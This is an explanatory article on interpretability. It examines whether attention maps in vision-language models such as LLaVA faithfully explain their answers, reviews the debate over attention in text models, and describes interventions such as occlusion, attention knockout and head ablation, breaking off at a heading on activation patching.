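# Attention maps as explanations in vision-language models, and what editing attention shows about them

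## What is an attention map in a vision-language model, and when would it count as an explanation?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph and the question "What color is the man's shirt?", it might write "The man's shirt is yellow." Inside the network, numbers called attention weights set how much each word of that answer draws on each part of the input. An attention map shows the weights for the image as a heat map laid over the picture. People often take the map as an explanation because its bright areas look like the places the answer came from.

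The stakes are high for some users. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a rival kind of map, gives the examples of a radiologist reading a generated report and an auditor checking a claim. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) notes that heat maps increasingly accompany medical VLMs' answers about chest X-rays. Developers also use the maps to work out why a model got a question wrong, and *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive tool for this. Whether people should trust the maps depends on what the attention weights do in the model.

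### From image to answer

Drawing an attention map requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all research uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example because researchers still run experiments on it. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) built it from an image encoder (CLIP), a small connector network and a language model with seven billion parameters (Vicuna-7B).

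The encoder cuts a 336×336-pixel image into a 24×24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each of the 576 patches into a vector, a list of numbers. The patches exchange information inside the encoder, so each vector contains both local detail and some of the global structure of the scene, as the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. The connector then converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the 576 converted vectors are the image tokens. Other configurations use more tokens, and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) ran experiments with up to five groups of 576 per image, or 2,880 in all.

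The question also becomes a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. LLaVA places the image tokens before the question tokens and feeds the whole sequence through the language model's 32 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, called its hidden state, in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

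### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form of attention that these models use. With the mask written as a separate term, it is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

An attention head is one unit that carries out this computation. It multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head uses queries and keys only to match tokens, and the values carry the content it passes on. Q, K and V are matrices that hold these vectors, one row per token. QKᵀ is a table with a score for each pair of tokens, and a high score means that one token's query fits the other's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query vector, keeps the scores from growing so large that training suffers.

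The mask M is 0 where one token can attend to another and −∞ where it cannot. In a language model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. A score of −∞ becomes a weight of 0. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for a token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

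An attention weight multiplies a token's value vector, so the token's contribution to the output depends on both. A weight of 0.67 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, which is one reason some tokens, known as attention sinks, can receive a lot of attention but contribute little.

Each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B runs 32 attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and then combines their outputs. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head would average different kinds of information together. They also looked at the patterns of individual heads and suggested that attention might have the side benefit of making models more interpretable.

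Because the image comes before the question, the mask prevents image tokens from attending to the question. The question tokens can attend to the image, and the last token can attend to both. Visual information may therefore reach the last token through the question tokens, and a map of the last token's attention to the image would not show that indirect route.

### Two ways to connect image and text

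LLaVA puts image and text tokens in one sequence. The older design adds separate cross-attention layers to the language model, where the queries come from text tokens and the keys and values come from image tokens. *Flamingo* (2022) inserted these layers into a frozen language model, before every block in its smallest version and before every seventh block in its largest. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the single-sequence design has since become dominant, but that cross-attention trails it by only a few percent on most benchmarks when both get the same training.

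The same brightness means different things in the two designs. In a basic cross-attention layer, a text token can attend only to the image, so its weights on the image always add up to 1. In a single sequence, the weights are also spread over the question, the instructions and the answer so far, and the image may get only a small share. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) found that, averaged over layers, the last answer token's weights on all image tokens together came to about 10.9% in LLaVA-1.5 and 2.3% in Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open-weight model. If the software scales the colors to the brightest patch, maps from both designs look equally vivid.

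The designs also differ in what an image token represents. Böhle and colleagues point out that cross-attention leaves the encoder's image tokens unchanged, whereas a single-sequence model updates them at every layer along with the text tokens. A bright square in a map from layer 20 of LLaVA marks a patch's position, but by that layer the hidden state at that position also contains information from other tokens.

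The term "cross attention" can be misleading. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses it for the weights between output and image tokens in LLaVA, which has no cross-attention layers. The rest of this account concerns single-sequence models unless otherwise noted.

### A thousand maps for every word

To make a map, one takes the 576 weights that a head assigns from a text token to the image tokens, arranges them in the 24×24 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 such maps for every token of the answer, or 10,240 for a ten-token sentence. Published figures usually show one picture, and researchers disagree about several of the decisions needed to produce it from so many maps.

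Papers differ in which tokens' attention they map. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last token of the input text, reasoning that information flows forward through the sequence and collects there. *List Items One by One* (2024) averages over all the tokens of the user's request and highlights the top 20 patches, while *Attention Prompting on Image* averages over the output tokens. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, argue against using answer tokens and instead place the target word in the prompt. An answer token's attention depends on the words already written, so the map for the same word can change with the text before it. In their example, a map for a duck's neck highlights the wing.

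There is also no standard choice of layer. Chen and colleagues generally use the last one, *Attention Prompting on Image* treats the layer as a setting to tune, and *Focus on What Matters* (2025), a paper on medical models, averages over all layers and heads. *AnswerMap* tested three versions of attention as baselines: the layer that did best on 200 examples, the last layer, and rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers.

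Researchers often average attention maps over heads, which can hide what individual heads attend to. Kang and colleagues show that the average map of LLaVA-1.5-7B is sparse and noisy, whereas the 24th head of the 14th layer consistently highlights the object that the text names. If, for instance, one of 32 heads puts a weight of 0.32 on a patch and the others put nothing there, the average is 0.01. Taking the maximum over heads would preserve the 0.32, but it would also preserve a strong weight from a head that has no effect on the answer.

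Some researchers also clean the map. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) sets all attention to the first token to zero before averaging over layers, and Chen and colleagues subtract the maps of the marker tokens next to the target word. These steps may well be sensible, but they move the result further from the weights the model used. With a thousand candidate maps per word, a person who chooses by eye will probably find one that looks right.

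### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one shown to a judge who has to weigh a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

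They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is correct and make better decisions. The system is useful even though the highlighted words don't reflect how the model produced its output.

The same reasoning applies to the common practice of scoring attention maps by their overlap with a box that a person drew around the relevant object. The box records where a person would look for the evidence. Suppose a model correctly reports fluid around a lung because it has detected a tube inserted to drain the fluid. A faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly against a radiologist's box around the fluid, while a map that highlighted the fluid would score well and mislead the reader.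 Jacovi and Goldberg add that an evaluation should cover wrong answers as well as right ones, and human labels of what the model *should* use push the evaluation back towards measuring plausibility.

There may also be no region of the image that explains the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that LLaVA-RAD, a VLM for radiology, gave the same answer from the text alone in 99.1% of cases. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues showed LLaVA a picture of a garbage truck and asked about its door in two ways. The model agreed that the door was open and, when the question suggested it, that the door was closed. Each answer comes with an attention map, but the answers differ because the question was worded differently.

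Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, and they call for assessing how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Nobody can check faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers have to rely on proxies, which make different assumptions and can give different results.

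### Why a causal claim needs an intervention

"The answer came from this region" is a causal claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about research on model internals in general, and argues that the evidence should match the claim. An attention map is an observation of an ordinary run, so it can show a pattern that accompanies the answer. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that information can be visible inside a model without the model using it. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change something, such as the image, the hidden states or the attention weights, and see whether the answer changes.

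The LVLM-Interpret paper contains both kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse. One of the tool's functions is meant to find an explanation in a causal sense, the set of tokens whose masking would have changed the output. But the tool infers this set from the last layer's attention values without masking anything, so its result is a prediction that still needs to be tested. Elsewhere in the paper, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues did intervene on the input. They recolored a man's shirt in a photograph, and LLaVA's answer changed to match, which is good evidence that the answer depended on the shirt.

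Not everyone accepts that intervention should be the standard. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) aims to predict how a model will respond to new inputs, and argues that correlations can be used for this, much as geneticists learn from the link between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. This is a fair defense of attention patterns as predictors, but it does not help the radiologist, who wants to know what a particular answer was based on.

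An intervention can test whether an image region is necessary or sufficient for the model's answer. The region is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if it alone produces the answer. If a photograph contains two identical stop signs, each is sufficient for the answer "yes, there is a stop sign", but neither is necessary. A map that highlights only one of them would pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity. If the question is whether two cups have the same color, both cups are necessary and neither is sufficient.

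*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models, defines a measure for each of these two and scores agreement with human annotators separately. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's answer when the highlighted part is removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted part is kept, so a smaller drop is better.

For images, occlusion tests necessity by covering one patch at a time. *AnswerMap* aims to test sufficiency by cutting the image into horizontal and vertical bands, showing the model each band alone, and asking whether the relevant object is in it. On an 8×8 grid, this takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion. But the model is answering a yes/no question about each band, and a band in which it recognizes the object may not be enough to produce its answer to the original question.

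## What did the dispute over attention in text models settle?

Researchers shaded the words in sentences by their attention weights before they drew attention maps over photographs. In a series of papers in 2019 and 2020, they argued over whether the shading explained anything. Researchers now use several tests from those papers on VLMs too, but the models in the dispute were much simpler than LLaVA.

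A typical text model in this dispute had three parts. A recurrent network, usually a bidirectional LSTM, read the text word by word in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight and added up the weighted states. A final layer turned the sum into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Each text had one set of weights, so researchers didn't have to choose which of many attention maps to examine.

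### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They trained models for seven classification tasks, using texts that ranged from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries, as well as four question-answering tasks and one task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another.

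The study compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. Kendall's tau measured the agreement between rankings, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With the LSTM, the average tau across datasets and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention did with either.

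Irrelevant words can add noise to tau, as Jain and Wallace admit, but noise should have lowered all the correlations alike. Noise also can't explain why the average tau between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own. They suspect that the LSTM was the problem. Its hidden state for one word can contain information from the whole text, yet the map shows the weight as if it belonged to that word alone.

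For the second property, they froze the hidden states and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and for many texts the search found weights close to the maximum divergence. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights on that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

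Moving the attention weights did change the prediction in one case, when the model predicted from a discharge summary that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in those summaries indicate the disease very reliably.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test of attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, not whether a hidden state still represents its word. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of hidden states would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, by topic or by review rating.

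Removing the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, which is evidence for attention as an explanation. But it rarely changed the predicted class. In the models with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, neither removal changed the class in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because those models typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

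They then removed weights from the highest down until the decision flipped, and compared this with other orders. Removing the highest attention weights first often flipped the decision sooner than removing weights at random. Ordering by gradients worked better still. In every model whose encoder mixed in context from other words, the gradient order flipped the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models that attended over hundreds of words, a large share of the weights often had to be removed before the decision flipped, which is too many to explain the decision well.

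As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, the encoder mattered a great deal. Without an encoder to mix information between words, it took far fewer removals to flip the decision, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Four tests in reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, which a two-way classifier reduces to one number, so unsurprisingly, many combinations of weights give the same result.

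Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to train a model with equal attention weights on every word and see whether it did worse. On news articles about business and world affairs, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They argue that if a model performs as well without learned attention, its weights are a poor test case for either side. They therefore dropped both news datasets, which had supplied some of the evidence against attention as an explanation.

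Next they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much this alone changes the attention weights. On SST, a set of single sentences with positive or negative sentiment, the weights hardly changed. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. But I would not count such variation alone against attention, because two models can reach the same answer from different words.

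The other two tests work together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model, rewarding it for matching the original model's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original's. This answers their own objection, since the alternative weights now come from a complete model that works across a whole dataset. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversarial models with an average JSD above 0.4 and F1 scores similar to the originals'. So Jain and Wallace were right that very different maps can accompany the same predictions, but their text-by-text search exaggerated how easily this happens.

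Then they asked whether the weights were any use to a simpler model that looks at each word without its context. They fixed the weights in advance, trained the rest of the simple model, and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
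| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversarial weights were much worse on every dataset except anemia, so ordinary training does make attention partly reflect which words matter for the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to another model. On film reviews, the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905 while the simple model scored 0.700 with the same weights, so the LSTM evidently did not need its attention to favor informative words.

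### Do other weights with the same output refute the original ones?

Suppose an attention layer reads three tokens with the value vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 produce the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. But changing A changes the output only with the first set of weights, and changing C changes it only with the second. The set the model used correctly describes that run, even though the other set would have produced the same prediction.

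Therefore, the fact that other weights would give the same output does not show that these weights explain nothing. The experiments do refute a more specific claim, that the model called the review negative *because* it attended to "waste" and not to "was". With the hidden states held fixed, moving the attention would not have changed the output.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offer a reason for this. They measured how closely an LSTM's hidden states line up with their average, on a scale where 1 means they all point the same way. The figures ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, whereas random vectors scored as low as 0.02. Any weighted average of nearly identical vectors is nearly the same vector, so shuffling the attention weights can't change the result much. In such a model, a highlighted word marks a position that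 got a large attention weight, but other positions hold much the same information.

When Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states apart, the states' similarity score on film reviews fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. In these models, shuffling the attention weights did affect predictions, and the weights ranked the hidden states by importance more accurately. So the reason attention maps failed in the earlier experiments had a lot to do with what the encoder had put into the hidden states.

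Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second account does not discredit the first, and explanations should be evaluated by asking people. If it has to be faithful, they accept that alternative weights are a problem, and they warn researchers against looking to attention for the one true account of a prediction. They concede more here than the example with three tokens requires, but none of their four tests establishes faithfulness for a particular prediction.

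The dispute remained unresolved in later reviews. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, a mathematical study from 2024, concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable.

### Why start from attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, considered the dispute from the user's side. The goal of most papers in the dispute was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods are designed for this purpose, so Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would prefer attention.

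Some of these methods use gradients. A gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the word. Multiplying it by the word's input vector estimates how much the word contributed. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero even for an important word. Other methods pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Occlusion is also a saliency method.

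Bastings and Filippova argue mainly that saliency methods typically cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder may have mixed the words together. Convenience doesn't justify using attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They also cite an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them.

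This is a strong case against choosing attention first for a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered. It does not show that saliency methods are faithful, however. Erasing a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange. Some saliency methods have also proved unreliable, and a list of important words gives little information about how the model combined them. Bastings and Filippova still think attention is worth studying to understand what it does inside a model.

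### From one attention layer to a VLM

LLaVA's language model is a transformer, and transformers also have the problem of interchangeable weights. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that a head's output does not determine its weights when there are enough tokens. The output has a fixed number of entries, each of which puts one constraint on the weights, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 adds another. If there are more tokens than constraints, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output.

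Each attention head in LLaVA-1.5-7B outputs a vector with 128 entries, and the image alone has 576 tokens. Weight can therefore shift among the image tokens in at least 447 independent ways without changing the head's output. The proof does not guarantee that these shifts can be large, and they may have to be tiny in a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, a 2021 paper, adds that Brunner and colleagues considered only how the weights combine the values. The size of the key vectors also matters, because the weights are computed from queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter had similarly objected to weights that no trained model had produced.

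Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that cannot affect a head's output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In the middle layers of BERT, a transformer for text, raw attention peaked at the token that separates sentences, but effective attention did not. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, the size of BERT's heads, and their correlation fell as texts got longer. A map over 576 image tokens could therefore contain a lot of weight that does not affect the head's output, even before considering what later layers do with that output.

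Other findings transfer less easily. The nearly identical hidden states were a property of LSTMs. Brunner and colleagues found that tokens in BERT largely keep their identity, although context makes up more of each hidden state in deeper layers. The task may also matter. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, a 2019 study, found that equal attention weights barely hurt text classification and argued that results from such models might not generalize. Bastings and Filippova note that equal weights seriously hurt translation.

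Edits to attention are also harder to interpret in a VLM than in the LSTM models, where all the information the final layer received about the text came through one set of weights. If someone changes one head's weights in a VLM and the answer stays the same, other heads or later layers may have supplied the same information. Serrano and Smith had warned that multi-head attention might behave differently. They had also warned that counting flipped decisions is too crude for models that generate text, because almost any change might alter the next word. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, a paper on language models, still called the explanatory value of attention weights contested.

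### When a bright region counts against the answer

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which extended the dispute to images early on, raised a problem that the original dispute had mostly overlooked. Attention weights are never negative, so a map looks the same whether a bright region raised the model's confidence in its answer or lowered it.

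Their test removes the input with the largest explanation weight and measures the change in the probability of the original answer. Suppose a model gives "donut" a probability of 0.8, and removing the map's brightest region raises it to 0.9. The region had been lowering the probability of that answer, so a map that presents it as support fails the test. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: cutting it out, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token or, for an image region, a vector of zeros.

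The test covered nine datasets, two of which, VQA 2.0 and GQA, contain questions about images. On VQA 2.0, raw attention failed in 40% of cases. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the failures to 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 27%, so the gradient's size also helped.

The results were less encouraging for the study's two transformers, LXMERT and VisualBERT, which answered only the image questions. Raw attention failed in 45.4% of cases, hardly better than the 46.8% for random weights, and multiplying by the gradient lowered the failure rate only to 28.7%. A related method that combines weights and gradients across all layers had the lowest failure rate, 21.2%.

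Raw attention was still much better than random at finding regions that affected the answer's probability, whether they raised or lowered it. Removing the regions it ranked highest lowered that probability by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random regions. The violation test also ignores effect size, so a region that lowers the probability slightly counts the same as one that nearly changes the answer. A high failure rate is a reason not to assume that a bright region supports the answer, but it doesn't show that the region was irrelevant.

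Unlike current VLMs, these models chose from a fixed list of answers, with 3,130 options for VQA 2.0. They also had fewer layers than LLaVA, and Liu and colleagues found that adding layers to text models made nearly every explanation method fail more often. Deletion tests on VLMs that write their own answers came later.

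## How is attention edited, and what does each edit measure?

Anyone with a VLM's weights can pause a run at any layer, change some of the intermediate values and let the run continue. Researchers intervene in six main ways. Two change attention weights, a third overrides the output of whole heads, and the other three leave the attention computation alone and change its inputs.

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed |
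|---|---|---|
| Covering a region | Pixels in part of the image | The question, the other pixels and the model |
| Attention knockout | Which tokens can read which others, in chosen layers and heads | The content of every token |
| Disabling a head | The output of that head | The other heads in the same layer |
| Moving or scaling attention | The size of the attention weights | The content of every token |
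| Activation patching | The hidden states of chosen tokens | The hidden states of all other tokens |
| Key-value swap | The keys and values stored for the image | The keys and values stored for the text |

The model recomputes everything that comes after the edit, so the last column describes only the moment of the intervention.

### Covering part of the image

Researchers can cover a region without access to the model's internals. They paint over it, ask the same question again and compare the answers. Because the image encoder processes the altered picture, the covered content is also missing from the tokens of other patches, which might otherwise have picked some of it up. Covering therefore measures the region's total effect on the answer, by whatever route it reaches the last token.

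*R³Sieve* (2026) applied this to 115 questions about object attributes. It compared graying out the object with graying out another region of the same size. It measured the margin between the correct option's logit, its raw score before softmax, and the highest logit among the other options. Graying out the object reduced this margin by 13.32 more than graying out the other region did.

If the answer doesn't change, the region wasn't necessary for it, though the model may still have used the region, as in the photograph with two identical stop signs. If the answer changes, the result doesn't show how the information travelled or whether attention to that region contributed.

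Researchers can also do the reverse and keep only the relevant region. *R³Sieve* blurred everything except the object and the pixels just around it, which corrected more answers than it made wrong. The background had evidently been affecting some answers, although blurring it may also have made the object easier to find.

### Attention knockout

Knockout prevents one group of tokens from attending to another. Geva and colleagues introduced it for text models in 2023. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) used it to trace how visual information reaches the answer in LLaVA models.

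The edit uses the mask M in the attention formula. Each row of the score table belongs to a token, and each column to a token it can attend to. To stop the last token from attending to the image, the researcher adds −∞ to the scores in the last token's row and the image tokens' columns. This sets the image tokens' weights in that row to 0, and the remaining weights grow so that the row still adds up to 1, which is called renormalization.

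The direction of the edit is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula for the edited mask swaps the image and question tokens, although their text makes the intended direction clear. As printed, the formula would stop image tokens from attending to the question, which they already can't do.

A researcher can restrict the knockout to certain layers, heads and pairs of tokens. To test a map of the last token's attention, they would block only the patches the map highlights. A knockout can also begin partway through an answer. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, block access to the image from a chosen word of the answer onwards and keep everything the model has already computed.

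The usual measure is the fall in accuracy or in the probability of the original answer. If accuracy doesn't fall, Osaka and colleagues conclude only that the model could do without that connection at that point, on average, for those examples. The model may already have copied the information into other tokens, or it may have switched to another route because of the knockout, so the result doesn't show that it normally ignores the connection.

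### A worked example

Suppose a head reads three tokens, with attention weights of 0.5 on patch A, 0.3 on patch B and 0.2 on a text token. For simplicity, let each token's value be a single number, +1 for each patch and −1 for the text, and let a positive output mean "yes". The output is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the answer is "yes", and an attention map would show A as the brightest patch.

| Edit | Weights on A, B and text | Output |
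|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Knock out A | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Set A to zero without renormalizing | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Knock out B | 0.71, 0, 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Knock out A and B | 0, 0, 1 | −1 |
| Set A and B to zero without renormalizing | 0, 0, 0.2 | −0.2 |

Removing A leaves the answer at "yes" with either method because B carries the same information. The unchanged answer doesn't mean A was irrelevant, since A had the largest weight and supplied the largest part of the output. Removing both patches changes the answer to "no", so the model needs A or B but not both, which testing patches one at a time can't reveal.

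The two methods also measure different things. Let w be the total weight on the blocked tokens, b the weighted average of their values, and r the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The original output is wb + (1 − w)r. Knockout with renormalization makes the output r, a change of w(r − b). Zeroing the weights without renormalizing changes the output by −wb.

Knockout thus measures how much the blocked tokens differ from what the head would read in their place. If they are similar, the output hardly changes, however large the attention weight was. Mohankumar and colleagues found this similarity in LSTMs, whose hidden states were nearly identical. Without renormalization, the edit measures the blocked tokens' own contribution, but it also shrinks the output unnaturally. Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights to avoid this.

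The difference is greatest for an attention sink. Suppose a sink with a value of 0 gets a weight of 0.8, and a patch with a value of 1 gets the remaining 0.2, so the output is 0.2. Setting the sink's weight to zero doesn't change the output, because the sink added nothing to it. But knocking the sink out frees the weight that had limited the patch's contribution, which raises the patch's weight to 1 and the output from 0.2 to 1.

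*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports this pattern in a model that used its first token as a sink. Setting the sink's value to zero barely changed the model's mean squared error, which went from 0.01869 to 0.01867. Blocking attention to the sink and renormalizing the remaining weights raised the error to 0.14391. A drop in performance after a knockout may therefore come from the extra weight on the other tokens rather than from losing the blocked token's content.

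*Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) tracked where attention went in four VLMs when its edits removed that attention from a sink. The tokens of the image, the question and its answer options together received only 46% to 58% of it. The rest went to the fixed template around the prompt and to words the model had already generated.

A knockout that removes a share w of a token's attention multiplies the other weights by 1/(1 − w). Blocking an image that receives 2.3% of the attention therefore hardly changes them, but if a head puts 95% of its attention on the image, blocking it makes the other weights 20 times larger.

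### Disabling whole heads

A researcher can also replace a head's entire output, most simply with zeros. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) instead uses the average output of the other heads in the same layer, so that the layer's output keeps roughly its usual structure. This average may not be neutral, because the model multiplies each head's output by a different learned matrix, and a vector that is ordinary for one head may be unusual for another.

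Wang and colleagues then measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. A head is helpful if removing it lowers this probability on questions the model got right, and misleading if removing it raises the probability on questions the model got wrong. They also test these heads by making the outputs of the helpful ones larger and those of the misleading ones smaller.

Disabling an attention head measures what the head contributes from all the tokens it reads, including text. If disabling it changes the answer, the head matters, but its map over the image may not show why, because the effect could come from what the head reads in the question. To connect the effect to a region of the image, a researcher would have to block only that head's attention to that region.

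If removing one head changes nothing, other heads may perform the same function. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses this by ranking heads by causal effect and removing more and more of them. Removing heads together can reveal a dependence that removing one at a time misses, as removing both patches did in the worked example.

### Moving or scaling attention

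Researchers can strengthen or weaken attention instead of blocking it. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) compares several such edits. "Amplify" multiplies the weights on image tokens by a factor α greater than 1, "suppress" reduces them, and "focus" removes nearly all attention to anything except the image. The weights are then renormalized.

Amplifying the image's attention weights by a factor α changes its share of the attention from s to αs/(αs + 1 − s). Doubling the weights raises a share of 10.9%, the average given earlier for LLaVA-1.5, to 19.7%, but raises the 2.3% of Qwen2.5-VL to only 4.5%. Multiplying the weights by α is equivalent to adding log α to the scores before softmax, so a knockout is the case where α is 0.

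Scaling the attention to all image tokens by the same factor tests whether the total amount of attention to the image matters. The patches keep their relative brightness, so a map with colors scaled to its brightest patch would look the same before and after.

An edit can test *where* attention goes by keeping the image's total share fixed and changing only how it is divided among the patches. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) does this by mixing the previous step's attention pattern over the image into the current one. Mixing can also change how concentrated the attention is, so the paper also uses an edit that raises the current weights to a power, which changes their concentration without changing how the patches rank.

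Holding the total fixed matters because moving attention onto an object can otherwise take it from the text, and an improvement might then have nothing to do with the object. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses a related comparison to study why VLMs answer "yes" too often. It divides the input into system, image and text tokens, removes all attention from one group and gives it to the other two in proportion to their existing weights. This is the same as a knockout with renormalization if it is done separately for each head and each reading token. If the cause were too little attention to the image, taking attention from the system tokens or from the text should help about equally, since both raise the image's share.

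The most specific edit of this kind swaps two attention maps. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) studies a model that writes the coordinates of objects one after another. When the model is about to write point B, the experimenters give it the attention map from point A and check whether it writes A's coordinates. Damage alone would be unlikely to produce A's coordinates, so a successful swap is much better evidence of the map's role than a fall in accuracy.

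If moving attention doesn't change the answer, the values at the old and new locations may be similar, or the model may have got the information elsewhere. If the answer does change, the model's output can depend on where that attention goes. But the model didn't use the edited weights to produce its original answer, so the change doesn't prove that the original map explains that answer.

### Activation patching

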